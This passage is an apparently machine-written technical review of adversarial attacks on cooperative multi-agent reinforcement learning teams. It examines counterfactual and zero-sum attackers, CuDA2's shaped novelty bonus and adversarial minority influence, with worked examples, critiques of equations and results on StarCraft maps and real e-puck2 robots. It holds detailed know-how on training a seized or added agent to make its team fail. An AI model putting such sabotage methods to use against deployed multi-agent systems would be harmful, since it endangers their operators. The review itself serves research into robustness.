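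The counterfactual attack rewards the attacker for changing its teammates' actions, while the zero-sum attack rewards it for the team's loss, so this comparison matters most for influence rewards. In navigation, the counterfactual attack does more damage at all four rates with white-box access, and the zero-sum attack does more at all four with black-box access, but each of these gaps is smaller than the largest difference between the two random runs. On 3m at 25%, the two attacks are about equal with white-box access. With black-box access, the team wins 13.5% of its battles under the counterfactual attack and 52.8% under the zero-sum attack. Overall, the table gives no consistent reason to prefer the counterfactual attack's divergence reward to the zero-sum attack's negated team reward.

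### Why errors in the clones accumulate

The counterfactual attack was less effective than Liu and colleagues had expected, and they suspect the clones are the reason. A clone learns from recordings of a team playing well, so it isn't trained to predict what teammates do after things have gone wrong. The attack is meant to put the team in those situations.

The errors then compound. When the clone predicts a teammate's action slightly wrongly, the predicted next state is wrong too. The clone makes its next prediction from that state, which resembles the recordings less than the previous one did, so it is more likely to be wrong again. If a clone has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it will be wrong for an average of about half a step in a 10-step forecast and about 11 steps in a 50-step forecast. Making the forecast five times as long therefore makes the total error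 about twenty times as large.

Training the attacker on these forecasts can make the problem worse, because the attacker searches for actions that make the clones react dramatically. If a clone reacts that way only because its prediction is wrong, the attacker still receives the reward in training, but the real teammates behave as usual when it takes the same action.

The results partly support this explanation. In navigation, the counterfactual attack does less damage with clones than with the real policies at every rate. On 3m at 25%, however, it does slightly more damage with clones, while the zero-sum attack, which is also trained against clones, does less. In deception, the counterfactual attack is weak even with white-box access, where the attacker uses the real policies, so its weakness there must have another cause.

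### Adding attackers to a complete team

In *CuDA2*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) keep the negated team reward and add a bonus for driving teammates into unfamiliar positions. They also add attackers to the team instead of taking over existing members. They first train six Marines to beat six enemy Marines and fix the policies, then add $N$ attackers to the trained side, with $N$ from 1 to 3. They call this map (6+N)m-vs-6m and built a second version with eight Marines on each side.

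The attackers can bump into their teammates and push them out of formation, but they cannot shoot them. The attackers learn with the same team algorithm as the Marines did. Chen and colleagues compare their method with attackers that stand still, attackers that act at random, and attackers trained only on the negated team reward.

This design adds the attacker to the team as an extra unit instead of having it take over a member, so all six original members still face the six enemies they trained against. They lose nothing if the attacker merely runs away, and the extra unit may even help them by drawing enemy fire.

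Each Marine trained with five allies but has seven once the two attackers are added. Chen and colleagues do not explain how the fixed policies handle the extra units, or whether the policies receive any information about them. If they receive none, the attackers can influence the team only through collisions and the enemy's reactions.

### Measuring unfamiliarity with a random network

The bonus relies on random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* to encourage agents to explore. The method uses two neural networks. The target network $f$ has random parameters that never change, so it turns each input into an arbitrary but consistent list of numbers. The predictor network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce those numbers for the inputs it encounters. Its error,

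$$\Phi(s) = \|\hat f(s) - f(s)\|^2,$$

is small for inputs similar to those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones.

Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

Earlier exploration bonuses often rewarded an agent for failing to predict what would happen next. An agent trained that way can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can't predict the next image. A random target network avoids this because it always gives the same output for the same input, so the predictor can learn the output for a recurring input and the bonus fades.

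Chen and colleagues feed their networks only the map coordinates of the original Marines. They leave out health and shields, which run down in every battle regardless of what the attackers do. Before training the attackers, they train the predictor on battles in which the attackers act at random, so the bonus is largest when teammates end up in positions that random behaviour seldom causes. The predictor continues to learn during the attackers' training, so the bonus for a repeated trick gradually shrinks.

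### A bonus that cancels out

A novelty bonus could easily distract the attackers from making their teammates lose. If they earned more by pushing teammates into unusual states, they would learn to do that instead. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward each time it approached the goal but never reaching it.

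Potential-based reward shaping prevents this by paying for changes in a quantity and charging for their reversal. The cyclist would have lost on the far side of each circle what it gained on the near side. In CuDA2 the quantity, called the potential, is the predictor's error. Writing $\Phi_t$ for the error at step $t$, each attacker's reward is

$$r_t^\alpha = -r_t + \gamma \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t.$$

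Over a battle of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t(\gamma\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t) = (\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\gamma^2\Phi_2 - \gamma\Phi_1) + \dots + (\gamma^T\Phi_T - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi_{T-1}) = \gamma^T\Phi_T - \Phi_0.$$

Every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Chen and colleagues set $\Phi_T$ to zero at the end of the battle, which leaves only $-\Phi_0$. The starting positions determine that value before the attackers act. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and whichever policy was best without it is still best. The final potential must be zero because the attackers could otherwise increase their return by ending the battle with their teammates somewhere unusual.

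Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the potential takes the values 2, 5, 3 and 0 over a short battle. The bonuses are +3, −2 and −3, which total −2. If the attackers cause a bigger disturbance and the potential takes the values 2, 9, 1 and 0, the bonuses are +7, −8 and −1, which again total −2.

The bonus changes the timing of the feedback. The attackers receive some reward as soon as a teammate leaves its usual position, perhaps many steps before the team's damage output falls. This could help with the delay that makes deception hard to learn. Since the bonus doesn't change the best policy, if CuDA2 outperforms the negated reward alone, the attackers trained on the negated reward had not yet found that policy.

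The standard proof assumed that each state has a fixed potential, but the predictor's error for a given state changes as the predictor learns. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the result to potentials that change over time. The terms still cancel only if each $\Phi_t$ has the same value both times it is used. In CuDA2's published algorithm, the predictor trains once between the two uses, so the second value differs slightly from the first and a small part of the bonus remains. This remainder is probably minor, and reusing the first value would remove it.

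Preserving the best policy does not guarantee faster learning. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested such bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game whose rewards are so rare that agents need help to find any. One version subtracted all the agent's novelty bonuses at the end of the game. In long games the subtracted amount became enormous, and the agent never scored a point. A version that subtracted each bonus one step later, much as CuDA2 does, worked better but still scored significantly less than the plain novelty bonus. SMAC attackers get frequent feedback from the negated reward and depend less on exploration, so the same loss may not occur there.

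### Results with one, two and three attackers

Chen and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report the results as curves, with no table of numbers. On the six-Marine map, they placed one attacker in teams trained with QMIX, MAPPO and VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX that adds the members' scores together. All three teams had won nearly every battle without the attacker. An attacker trained with CuDA2 lowered their win rates more than one that stood still, acted randomly or was trained on the negated reward.

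Chen and colleagues then varied the number of attackers against QMIX teams on both maps. Each added attacker lowered win rates further. CuDA2 outperformed the negated reward most clearly with two or three attackers, so the evidence for the bonus is weakest with one attacker, the case closest to the takeover of a single team member. With two or three attackers, the attack also worked better against six Marines than against eight, which they attributed to the higher ratio of attackers to teammates.

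They also count allied deaths, but the count includes the attackers. An attacker that disrupts the team and escapes can therefore look less effective than one that just gets killed, so win rate is the safer measure.

To test what the shaping contributes, Chen and colleagues compared CuDA2 with a version that gives the novelty bonus directly, without subtracting it again. They ran two attackers on the eight-Marine map and plotted where each side's units spent their time. Under CuDA2, the teammates ranged over a wider area and the attackers left the fighting after disrupting it. With the plain bonus, the attackers stayed near the centre. Chen and colleagues conclude that CuDA2 influences the team more and keeps its attackers alive. The maps fit that conclusion, but they show movement, not defeats, and a team that moves around more is not necessarily fighting worse.

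### Unfamiliar situations need not be harmful ones

A fixed policy may act adequately in an unfamiliar situation. Neural networks often handle new inputs well when these resemble old ones in relevant ways. For instance, Gleave and colleagues' runner coped easily with blockers that moved at random.

CuDA2's measure can also be high when the teammates' observations are not new. It uses the Marines' absolute coordinates, while SMAC gives each unit the relative positions of the others. If the whole battle shifted a short distance north, the coordinates would be new and the predictor's error would rise, but each Marine would observe nearly the same thing and act much as before.

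Divergence has a different weakness, because it can reward an attacker when a teammate makes a good decision. Suppose that in cooperative navigation the attacker leaves its usual landmark and heads for a teammate's. If the teammate responds by switching to the vacated landmark, the attacker is rewarded for changing the teammate's actions, even though the team still covers both landmarks. If the teammate kept to its original course, one landmark would be left uncovered, but the attacker would receive no reward.

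Defences face the same difficulty. *The Security and Robustness of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL) Algorithms* (Liu, 2023) proposes training agents to act safely by making their policy diverge as far as possible from one that has learned to be unsafe. Liu points out that this guarantees only a different action, which could be unsafe in another way. He therefore adds a second objective that favours actions with little value to the unsafe policy. An attacker needs a similar second objective to tell harmful changes in its teammates from harmless ones. CuDA2 uses the negated team reward for this, while the counterfactual attack relies on divergence alone.

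## Adversarial minority influence: steering teammates towards a joint failure

Li and colleagues' method, adversarial minority influence (AMI), uses an influence reward meant to favour harmful changes in teammates' behaviour over harmless ones. A second learning agent picks a damaging action for each teammate, and the attacker earns extra reward when the teammates become likely to take those actions. The name comes from social psychology, where minority influence means a small group winning over a larger one. A first version appeared in 2023, and the peer-reviewed journal *Neural Networks* published the work in November 2025.

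Li and colleagues added an influence reward to AMI to address two difficulties. The first, which they call the influence problem, is that team members all react to one another, so the attacker can't easily tell which of its own actions matter. The second, the cooperation problem, is that the team can make up for one member's mistake, such as a Marine wasting a shot on the wrong enemy. The team fails when several members' actions fit together badly for many steps, for example when half the Marines advance and the other half hold back.

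### Splitting mutual information in two

To measure influence on one teammate, Li and colleagues start from the mutual information between the attacker's action at step $t$ and teammate $i$'s action at step $t+1$. The one-step delay gives the teammate time to observe what the attacker did, which avoids the timing problem in Liu and colleagues' divergence.

Mutual information is a difference between two entropies. Entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. Learning the attacker's action reduces the uncertainty about the teammate's next action by

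$$I(a_t^\alpha; a_{t+1,i}^\nu \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t^\nu) = \underbrace{H(a_{t+1,i}^\nu \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t^\nu)}_{\text{minority influence}} \; \underbrace{-\, H(a_{t+1,i}^\nu \mid s_t, a_t^\alpha, \mathbf{a}_t^\nu)}_{\text{majority influence}}.$$

Both entropies are conditioned on the current state and the teammates' current actions. The only difference is that one is also conditioned on the attacker's action.

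An attacker rewarded for mutual information can increase it by raising the first entropy or lowering the second. Lowering the second means making the teammate predictable from what the attacker just did. Li and colleagues argue that the easiest way to do this is for the attacker to change its own behaviour, since its parameters can change and its teammates' are fixed. It can learn actions that go along with what its teammates would do anyway. They call the term majority influence because the majority ends up shaping the attacker.

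Suppose the attacker switches between two enemy targets and a teammate usually fires at whichever one the attacker chose. The attacker's action is then a good predictor of the teammate's, so the mutual information between them is high. But two Marines firing at the same enemy is good teamwork, so the attacker would be rewarded for cooperating. Li and colleagues therefore drop the majority term and keep the minority term.

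### Whether the remaining term measures influence

A small example shows that the minority term does not reflect "solely the adversary's effect on victims", although Li and colleagues describe it that way. The attacker chooses action A or B, and a teammate then goes left or right.

| Attacker's choice | Teammate's chance of going left | Minority term | Entropy once the attacker's action is known | Mutual information |
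|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, evenly | 0.9 after A, 0.1 after B | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| A or B, evenly | 0.5 after either | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always A | 0.9 after A, 0.1 after B | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

In the first row, the teammate goes left half the time overall, because $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. An observer who doesn't know the attacker's action therefore has 1 bit of uncertainty about the teammate's action. Knowing the attacker's action reduces that to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

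In the second row, the teammate tosses a coin whatever the attacker does. The attacker has no influence, so mutual information is zero, but the minority term is still 1 bit. The term measures how unpredictable the teammate is to an observer who cannot see the attacker's action. Some of that unpredictability may come from the attacker and some from the teammate itself.

The last row shows a second weakness. An attacker that always chooses A steers the teammate left nine times in ten, but receives less than half as much reward as one that chooses at random. If the teammate obeyed perfectly, the first attacker would receive nothing and the second would receive one bit. The entropy term therefore favours an attacker that acts erratically to make its teammates erratic, even where consistently steering them in one direction would do more harm.

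The missing distinction in the second row matters less in training than it might seem, because a reward that the attacker cannot change adds the same amount to every policy and so does not affect what the attacker learns. However, the attacker can choose which situations its teammates end up in. It could earn the entropy reward by keeping them where their choice of action is already uncertain, such as on open ground with no enemy in range and several equally good directions to move, where this uncertainty may do the team very little harm.

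### Giving each teammate a target

The next step in the derivation removes the preference for erratic behaviour. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so raising it is the same as moving the teammate's action probabilities closer to a uniform distribution, $\mathcal{U}$: $H(p) = c - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathcal{U})$, where $c$ depends only on the number of actions. Li and colleagues point out that the target doesn't have to be uniform, and they replace it with a specific harmful action for each teammate.

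A second reinforcement learning agent, the targeted adversarial oracle, chooses these actions. At every step it receives the global state and every team member's current action, and outputs a target for each teammate's next action. The oracle is used only during training. Its objective is the attacker's main reward, so on SMAC it is meant to choose targets that lead to allied losses later in the battle, even if they look harmless at the time.

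The attacker then earns a reward for how close its teammates come to their targets:

$$I_t^\alpha = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}^\nu} d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi^\alpha}\left[p_\phi(a_{t+1,i}^\nu \mid s_t, \tilde a, \mathbf{a}_t^\nu)\right],\; a_{t+1,i}^\tau\right).$$

Here $a_{t+1,i}^\tau$ is the target action for teammate $i$, and $p_\phi$ is a network that predicts the teammate's next action. The attacker needs this network because it has no access to the teammates' own probabilities. The function $d$ measures how close the prediction is to the target. For discrete actions, Li and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a distribution that gives the target probability 1, and reverse the sign. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the target action, this simplifies to $-2(1-p)$, which rises from −2 at $p=0$ to 0 at $p=1$. For continuous actions,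 $d$ is the probability density that the network gives to the target.

With "left" as the target, the steady attacker in the table's last row scores $-2(1-0.9) = -0.2$ and the random one in the first row scores −1. Targeting therefore corrects the preference for randomness. It still does not isolate the attacker's influence, because a teammate that was going left anyway also produces −0.2.

### What the attacker gets credit for

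The expectation in the formula averages over every action the attacker might have taken, weighting each by its probability under the attacker's policy. Li and colleagues include this average so that the attacker cannot adjust a single action to fit in with its teammates. Because of the averaging, the predicted probabilities also do not depend on which action the attacker actually took.

This makes training harder. In the first row of the table, with "left" as the target, an attacker that chooses A and B with equal probability gets a reward of −1 at that step whichever action it takes. PPO learns from differences in what follows each action, and here there are none. A reward based on the action taken would have been −0.2 after A and −1.8 after B, so the attacker would immediately learn that A sends the teammate left.

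The attacker still gets credit for reaching situations in which its usual behaviour moves the teammates towards their targets. That may be most of what matters in StarCraft, where a unit moves only a short way in one step and a teammate's reaction can take several steps to develop. But the influence problem was to find out which of the attacker's actions have an effect, and the averaged reward gives almost no information about which actions change the teammates' immediate responses. The only remaining link between the attacker's action and the reward for those responses is that the oracle sees the action before it names the targets.

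### How the oracle could learn its targets

The published equation for the oracle raises a bigger question. Li and colleagues define the value of naming target $a^\tau$ as

$$Q^\tau(s, a^\tau, a^\alpha) = r^\alpha + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\tau(s', a'^\tau, a'^\alpha)\right].$$

The target appears on the left side of the equation, but nothing on the right side depends on it. The teammates never receive the target, and the attacker chooses its actions from its own history alone, so neither the reward nor the next state changes when the oracle outputs a different target. The equation therefore gives every target in a given situation the same value.

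Li and colleagues acknowledge that targets affect the game only indirectly, by changing the attacker's reward and thereby its later policy. That effect appears only in games played after the attacker's next update, but PPO evaluates a target by what followed in the same game. Taken literally, the method therefore does not systematically train the oracle to choose harmful targets.

The oracle's behaviour suggests that it did learn something. In a battle on 10m vs 11m that Li and colleagues analysed, it output nearly fixed targets for two teammates that responded strongly to the attacker, and more varied targets for a third that responded weakly. They interpret this as adaptation, because an attacker that cannot steer a teammate to its worst action can still keep it from its best one. The code may differ from the equation, or part of the benefit may come from pushing teammates towards any definite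 action. Replacing the oracle with one that outputs random but consistent targets would test the second possibility, but Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

They also prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges when there are finitely many states and actions. The proof treats the policies as fixed, so it does not cover training, during which the attacker, the oracle and the prediction network all change together.

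### The combined reward and the training loop

In the attacker's combined reward, $r_t^\alpha + \lambda I_t^\alpha$, the weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0.03 to 0.1 on SMAC and from 0.01 to 1 on the simulated robots. Unlike CuDA2's novelty bonus, the influence term does not cancel out over a battle, so a large $\lambda$ can change which policy is best. The attacker may then bring its teammates closer to their targets even when another policy would cause more losses.

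Training repeats five steps:

1. The attacker plays a batch of games with its teammates, while the oracle names targets.
2. The prediction network trains on the teammates' recorded actions.
3. PPO updates the oracle, using only the attacker's main reward.
4. The algorithm computes the influence reward and adds it to the main reward.
5. PPO updates the attacker, using the combined reward.

This loop avoids most of the problems Liu and colleagues had with their clones. The real teammates supply the responses during the games, and the prediction network only helps to calculate a reward. The network predicts only one step ahead, so its errors do not compound. It also trains on games the attacker has already disturbed, which include teammates in difficulty.

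### Results on twelve simulated tasks

Li and colleagues tested AMI on six SMAC maps and six tasks from Multi-Agent MuJoCo (MAMujoco). MAMujoco divides the joints of one simulated robot body among several agents, which share a reward for moving the body quickly in one direction. The teammates had all been trained with MAPPO. The attacker always took over the first member of the team, and in MAMujoco it was rewarded mainly for slowing the body down. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds and also tried the attack on ten real robots.

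They compared AMI with four other ways of training the attacker:

- The method of Gleave and colleagues, adapted to teams, uses the main reward alone ($\lambda = 0$).
- A 2021 method by Wu, Guo and colleagues finds the part of the opponent's observation to which it is most sensitive, and trains the attacker to disturb that part.
- Another 2021 method, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, was built for games in which one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. The attacker increases its own reward and reduces its opponent's at the same time.
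- GMA, published by Zan, Zhu and Hu in 2023, normally falsifies observations. Li and colleagues let it choose the seized member's actions directly, which turns it into a takeover.

All five methods used the same network structure and shared training settings. AMI did best in 10 of the 12 tasks.

Chance is unlikely to explain that record. The published settings list three values of $\lambda$ for SMAC and four for MAMujoco, but single values for the other methods. If Li and colleagues chose the best $\lambda$ for each task from the same runs they report, AMI had three or four chances to come first and each competitor had one. Even with that advantage, if all the methods were equally good, AMI would come first in 10 or more tasks only about 1% of the time.

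The size of the advantage is harder to judge because Li and colleagues plot the attacker's reward but do not give win rates for SMAC, which would show how many more battles the team lost. In the 10m vs 11m battle, the AMI attacker's teammates reached the enemy at different times and spread their fire over several targets, which is at least the kind of joint failure the method is meant to produce.

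The MAMujoco results are weaker evidence that the attacker misleads its teammates. In HalfCheetah 6x1, six agents each control one joint of a running body. The attacker's joint pushes directly on the rest of the body, so the attacker can slow the run even if its teammates respond as well as possible.

### Which parts of the method help

Li and colleagues tested the components of AMI on one SMAC map, 3s5z vs 3s6z, and on HalfCheetah 6x1.

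A set of ablation tests changed one component of the attack at a time. The first version removed the oracle, so the attacker's influence reward was just the minority term. The second kept the oracle but put the majority term back. Both changes weakened the attack, and on HalfCheetah 6x1 the version with the majority term did worse than an attacker with no influence reward.

Adding ordinary mutual information to the attacker's reward also worked badly. Across four weights, the attacker often did worse than one trained on the main reward alone, and the results got worse as the weight increased. This fits the argument that mutual information rewards an attacker for cooperating.

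The name "influence reward" obscures the difference between measuring influence accurately and being useful for training an attacker. In the left-and-right example, the minority term was the more useful starting point for an attack, although only mutual information correctly indicated when the attacker had no influence. The experiments support using the minority term as a training reward, but they are not evidence that it measures influence accurately.

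A later attack tries to lower mutual information instead of raising it. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide a team into two groups and estimate how much information one group's actions carry about the other group's actions and next observations. To reduce that quantity, their attacker blanks out the parts of one group's observations that carry most information about the other group, and changes members' actions so that the groups no longer act together. Lee and colleagues designed the attack for training more robust teams, and it needs much more access than taking over one member. They reason that members with high mutual information are probably coordinating well, which agrees with the result for AMI.

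Li and colleagues tried five closeness measures on the SMAC map and found that the choice made little difference. This result is less informative than it looks, because three of the five measures differ only by a constant and a scale factor. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the target action, the three are $-2(1-p)$, $-(1-p)$ and $p$. Adjusting $\lambda$ can undo the difference in scale. The constant might have mattered, because a reward that is never positive encourages the attacker to end the battle quickly and one that is never negative encourages it to prolong the battle, but that effect was evidently small.

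The weight $\lambda$ mattered more. Of the values 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, the best was 0.1 on the SMAC map and 1 on HalfCheetah 6x1, and larger values weakened the attack. Li and colleagues suggest this is because very large rewards can make the value network unstable, and because a heavy weight magnifies the prediction network's errors and makes the attacker focus on the next step at the expense of later ones. An attacker using AMI on a new team would probably have to search for a suitable weight, which takes more simulated games.

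### How much access the black-box attack needs

AMI is a black-box attack only in the sense that the attacker does not use the internals of the teammates' policies. The published algorithm lists those policies among its inputs because the teammates have to play in every training game. The oracle and the prediction network also use the global state and every teammate's actions. On SMAC, the simulator also has to count casualties to provide the main reward.

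An outsider would have difficulty getting all this without also getting the parameters, because anyone who can run many copies of a policy on their own computers usually has the file that contains its parameters. The exceptions are special cases, such as when the operator offers the policies through a remote service or stores them on a device that runs them without revealing their parameters. Developers who test their own team already have full access, so the restriction doesn't hinder them, and it makes the test easier to apply to different kinds of policy.

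Other researchers use the term more strictly. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its proposed attacks with one that first trains an imitation of the team's policy on 5,000 steps of play. Although that attack never runs the real policy to plan its moves, the paper classes it as assuming more knowledge than the proposed attacks.

In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider control over a member's actions a strong assumption that seldom holds in practice. Their own attack, AdapAM, only falsifies observations once deployed, but its training also assumes control of the environment and of the attacked member's actions. AdapAM and adversarial minority influence therefore differ mainly in what the attacker can do after deployment.

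### Independent tests and later attacks

The same group ran AMI as a comparison for AdapAM, so their results are an independent test of AMI. They attacked teams trained with QMIX, whereas Li and colleagues had used MAPPO, and added tasks from Google Research Football, a simulated football game. AMI again controlled one fixed team member, while AdapAM chose a member to attack at each step and falsified its observation so that it would take a harmful action. Each cell gives the team's reward and, where the task has one, its win rate.

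| Task | No attack | AMI | AdapAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC 1c3s5z | 20 / 100% | 12.27 / 17% | 9.02 / 0% |
| SMAC 8m | 20 / 100% | 13.30 / 25% | 9.57 / 0% |
| SMAC bane vs bane | 20 / 100% | 15.52 / 36% | 13.21 / 22% |
| SMAC 27m vs 30m | 19.24 / 94% | 15.68 / 39% | 13.87 / 28% |
| Football: counterattack | 5.21 / 100% | 0.95 / 5% | 0.56 / 0% |
| Football: 3 vs 1 | 5.43 / 100% | 1.37 / 16% | 0.99 / 0% |
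| Particle world: spread | −546.99 | −1006.24 | −1059.49 |
| Particle world: reference | −9.72 | −36.82 | −38.80 |

AMI did heavy damage to teams on which its designers had not tested it, including teams of 27 Marines in which it controlled only one. AdapAM did more damage in all eight tasks. Its advantage may come largely from its freedom to pick a different team member at every step, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of AMI's reward.

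The results from Chen, Wang and colleagues confirm that AMI damages a team. They don't show whether the influence reward contributes to the damage, because the study did not include an attacker trained on the main reward alone. The evidence on that question is still Li and colleagues' own comparison.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that the AMI experiments do not establish whether the teammates fail because of the attacker's influence or because they have lost an ally. They report that making one member act at random already increases failures sharply. Unlike Chen and colleagues with CuDA2, Li and colleagues did not test a random or motionless member.

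The objection applies to the total damage more than to AMI's lead over other attackers. Every method in the comparison took the same member from the team, so losing an ally cannot by itself explain why AMI did better. But AMI's attacker may have learned a more harmful way of withholding its help, and the rewards alone do not rule that out.

In their own attack, Peng and colleagues avoid the difficulty by leaving the team complete. They add neutral units that take no part in the fight and train them to make the team fail. The team's win rate fell from 95% to 8% on 8m and from 96% to 0% on MMM, a map with mixed units. Outsiders can therefore ruin a team's performance through their behaviour alone. The attacker could choose how many neutral units to use, so the experiments do not show how much a single seized team member could achieve in the same way.

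Other work from 2025 changes which members are attacked. AMI takes whichever member it is given, which in the experiments was the first. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for the most vulnerable group of agents at one level and learns the most damaging policies for them at another. The search needs recordings of the system in operation, which a defender can obtain more easily than an attacker. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that starts with one member and then moves to the teammates that respond to help it.

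*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups AMI with Wolfpack as attacks that exploit the members' dependence on one another. Wolfpack also has to interfere with the helpers, while AMI leaves them alone and relies on their fixed policies to turn one member's behaviour into a wider failure. None of these later attacks both keeps AMI's restriction to one assigned member and tests a better influence reward against AMI's.

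## Physical limits and behaviour that looks plausible

Li and colleagues describe their attacker as taking "physically plausible actions". The phrase could mean any of three things, and work on adversarial policies often runs them together:

- Legality: the attacker takes only actions that the seized member could take, and obeys the same physics.
- Bounded deviation: the attacker departs from the member's normal behaviour by no more than a set amount.
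- Inconspicuousness: somebody watching the team would not notice the attack.

A Marine that walks away from the fight at the first step makes a legal move, but it abandons its normal behaviour entirely, so any spectator would notice.

The confusion probably comes from attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker may change a picture only by a set amount. If that amount is small enough, people can't see the change, so one limit covers both deviation and visibility. With actions, limiting the deviation doesn't limit how noticeable it is. A delivery robot that takes one wrong turn in a hundred deviates very little, but people will notice if that turn sends it down the stairs. A Marine that nobody can see may do the opposite of its usual job for a whole battle without being noticed.

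### What limits minority influence

In AMI, the attacker can take only legal actions, because its network chooses from the same actions as the member's original policy, and the simulator or the robot's motors carry them out. For example, a seized Marine can't shoot its own side or move faster than the others.

AMI doesn't limit how far the attacker's behaviour can move from that of the team member it replaced. The attacker's reward, $r_t^\alpha + \lambda I_t^\alpha$, doesn't compare its actions with those of the original policy. PPO's clipping only restrains how far each update moves the attacker from its own previous version, so over many updates the attacker can end up behaving nothing like the original member.

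The attacker's reward has no term for how its behaviour looks to an observer either. Normal-looking behaviour could still emerge if it helped to mislead the teammates, but training would remove it once it stopped increasing the reward. In Li and colleagues' example on the 10m vs 11m map, the attacker entices teammates to turn back. After the Marines that arrived first have died, it walks up to the enemy and gets itself killed.

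### Ten robots in a real arena

Li and colleagues also tried AMI on ten e-puck2s, small robots designed for teaching engineering. They believe this was the first real-world test of an adversarial policy. In the rendezvous task, the robots started at random positions in an indoor arena and had to gather in one place. One robot was the attacker and the rest were its teammates.

All the policies learned in simulation, and their parameters were frozen before they ran on the robots, so the attacker could not adapt to real wheels and sensors. The attacker trained using AMI's influence reward with weight $\lambda = 0.003$.

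Li and colleagues compared AMI with the same four attacks as in the simulated tasks and ran each method ten times on the real robots. AMI scored highest both in simulation and on the robots. On the robots, its average score was 5.43 above that of the best competing attack, and its lead over each of the four was statistically significant (p < .05 in a paired t-test). Making four comparisons does not weaken this result, because AMI had to beat every competitor. However, the paper does not report how many separately trained attackers each method used in its ten runs. If each method used only one, the test gives little evidence about whether AMI would produce a better attacker if the attackers were trained again.

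The robots' behaviour is more informative than the score. Under the other four attacks, the attacker drove away and its nine teammates gathered as usual. Under AMI, one teammate left the group and joined the attacker. The attacker's absence from the group can't explain this, because it was also absent under the other attacks. Li and colleagues show the final positions in photographs but do not report how many of the ten AMI runs ended this way.

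The score is ambiguous because the attacker's own distance from the others counts towards it. Suppose it adds up the distance for every pair of robots, and that the robots in each group stand close together. The attacker could then earn the following scores:

| Final positions | Score over all ten robots | Score over the nine teammates only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker alone, 1 m from the group | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0 |
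| Attacker and one teammate, 1 m from the group | 2 × 8 × 1 = 16 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Attacker alone, 1.8 m from the group | 9 × 1.8 = 16.2 | 0 |

At equal distances, an attacker earns much more by luring one teammate away than by leaving alone. But it can match that score alone by driving far enough. AMI's lead of 5.43 could therefore come from lured teammates, longer distances or both. Excluding the attacker from the calculation, as in the last column, would remove this ambiguity.

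A second experiment with ten e-puck2 robots, in an arena of 2 m by 2 m, suggests that an attacker can mislead real teammates without an influence reward. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), the attackers learned only to minimise the team's reward. The study tested several teams, most of them trained with some defence. The attacker still misled one or more robots in four of the defended teams.

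The undefended team did worse, with several robots malfunctioning and failing to gather, but the study attributes this to real-world conditions that the team could not handle. Real robots collide, and their friction, sensor readings and movements differ from those in the simulation, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure the attacker caused. This is less of a problem in the trial of AMI, because the teammates there gathered normally under four of the five attacks.

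### Partial control and its budget

A limit on deviation needs a formula, and Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, provide one. They consider an attacker that meets resistance while hijacking an agent and so controls it only part of the time. At each step, the attacker chooses the action with probability $\epsilon_\pi$, and the agent's original policy chooses it otherwise. If $\bar\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi^\alpha$ the attacker's, the agent's behaviour follows the mixture

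$$\pi^{mix}(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon_\pi)\,\bar\pi(a \mid s) + \epsilon_\pi\,\pi^\alpha(a \mid s).$$

The attacker looks for the $\pi^\alpha$ that minimizes the other agent's expected return under this mixture. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues call $\epsilon_\pi$ the attack budget, which ranges from 0 (no attack) to 1 (full control by the attacker). The budget resembles the attack rates in the earlier navigation and 3m experiments, except that here the attacker does not choose when to attack.

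Suppose the original policy fires with probability 0.9 and retreats with probability 0.1, while the attacker always retreats. With a budget of 0.2, the agent fires with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and retreats with probability 0.28. The total variation distance between this policy and the original, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities, is 0.18. This distance can't exceed the budget, whatever the attacker does.

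The measure ignores how similar two actions are. If a robot always turns by exactly 10 degrees and the attacker makes it turn by 11, the distance between the attacker's policy and the original is 1, the maximum. It would also be 1 if the attacker drove the robot into a wall.

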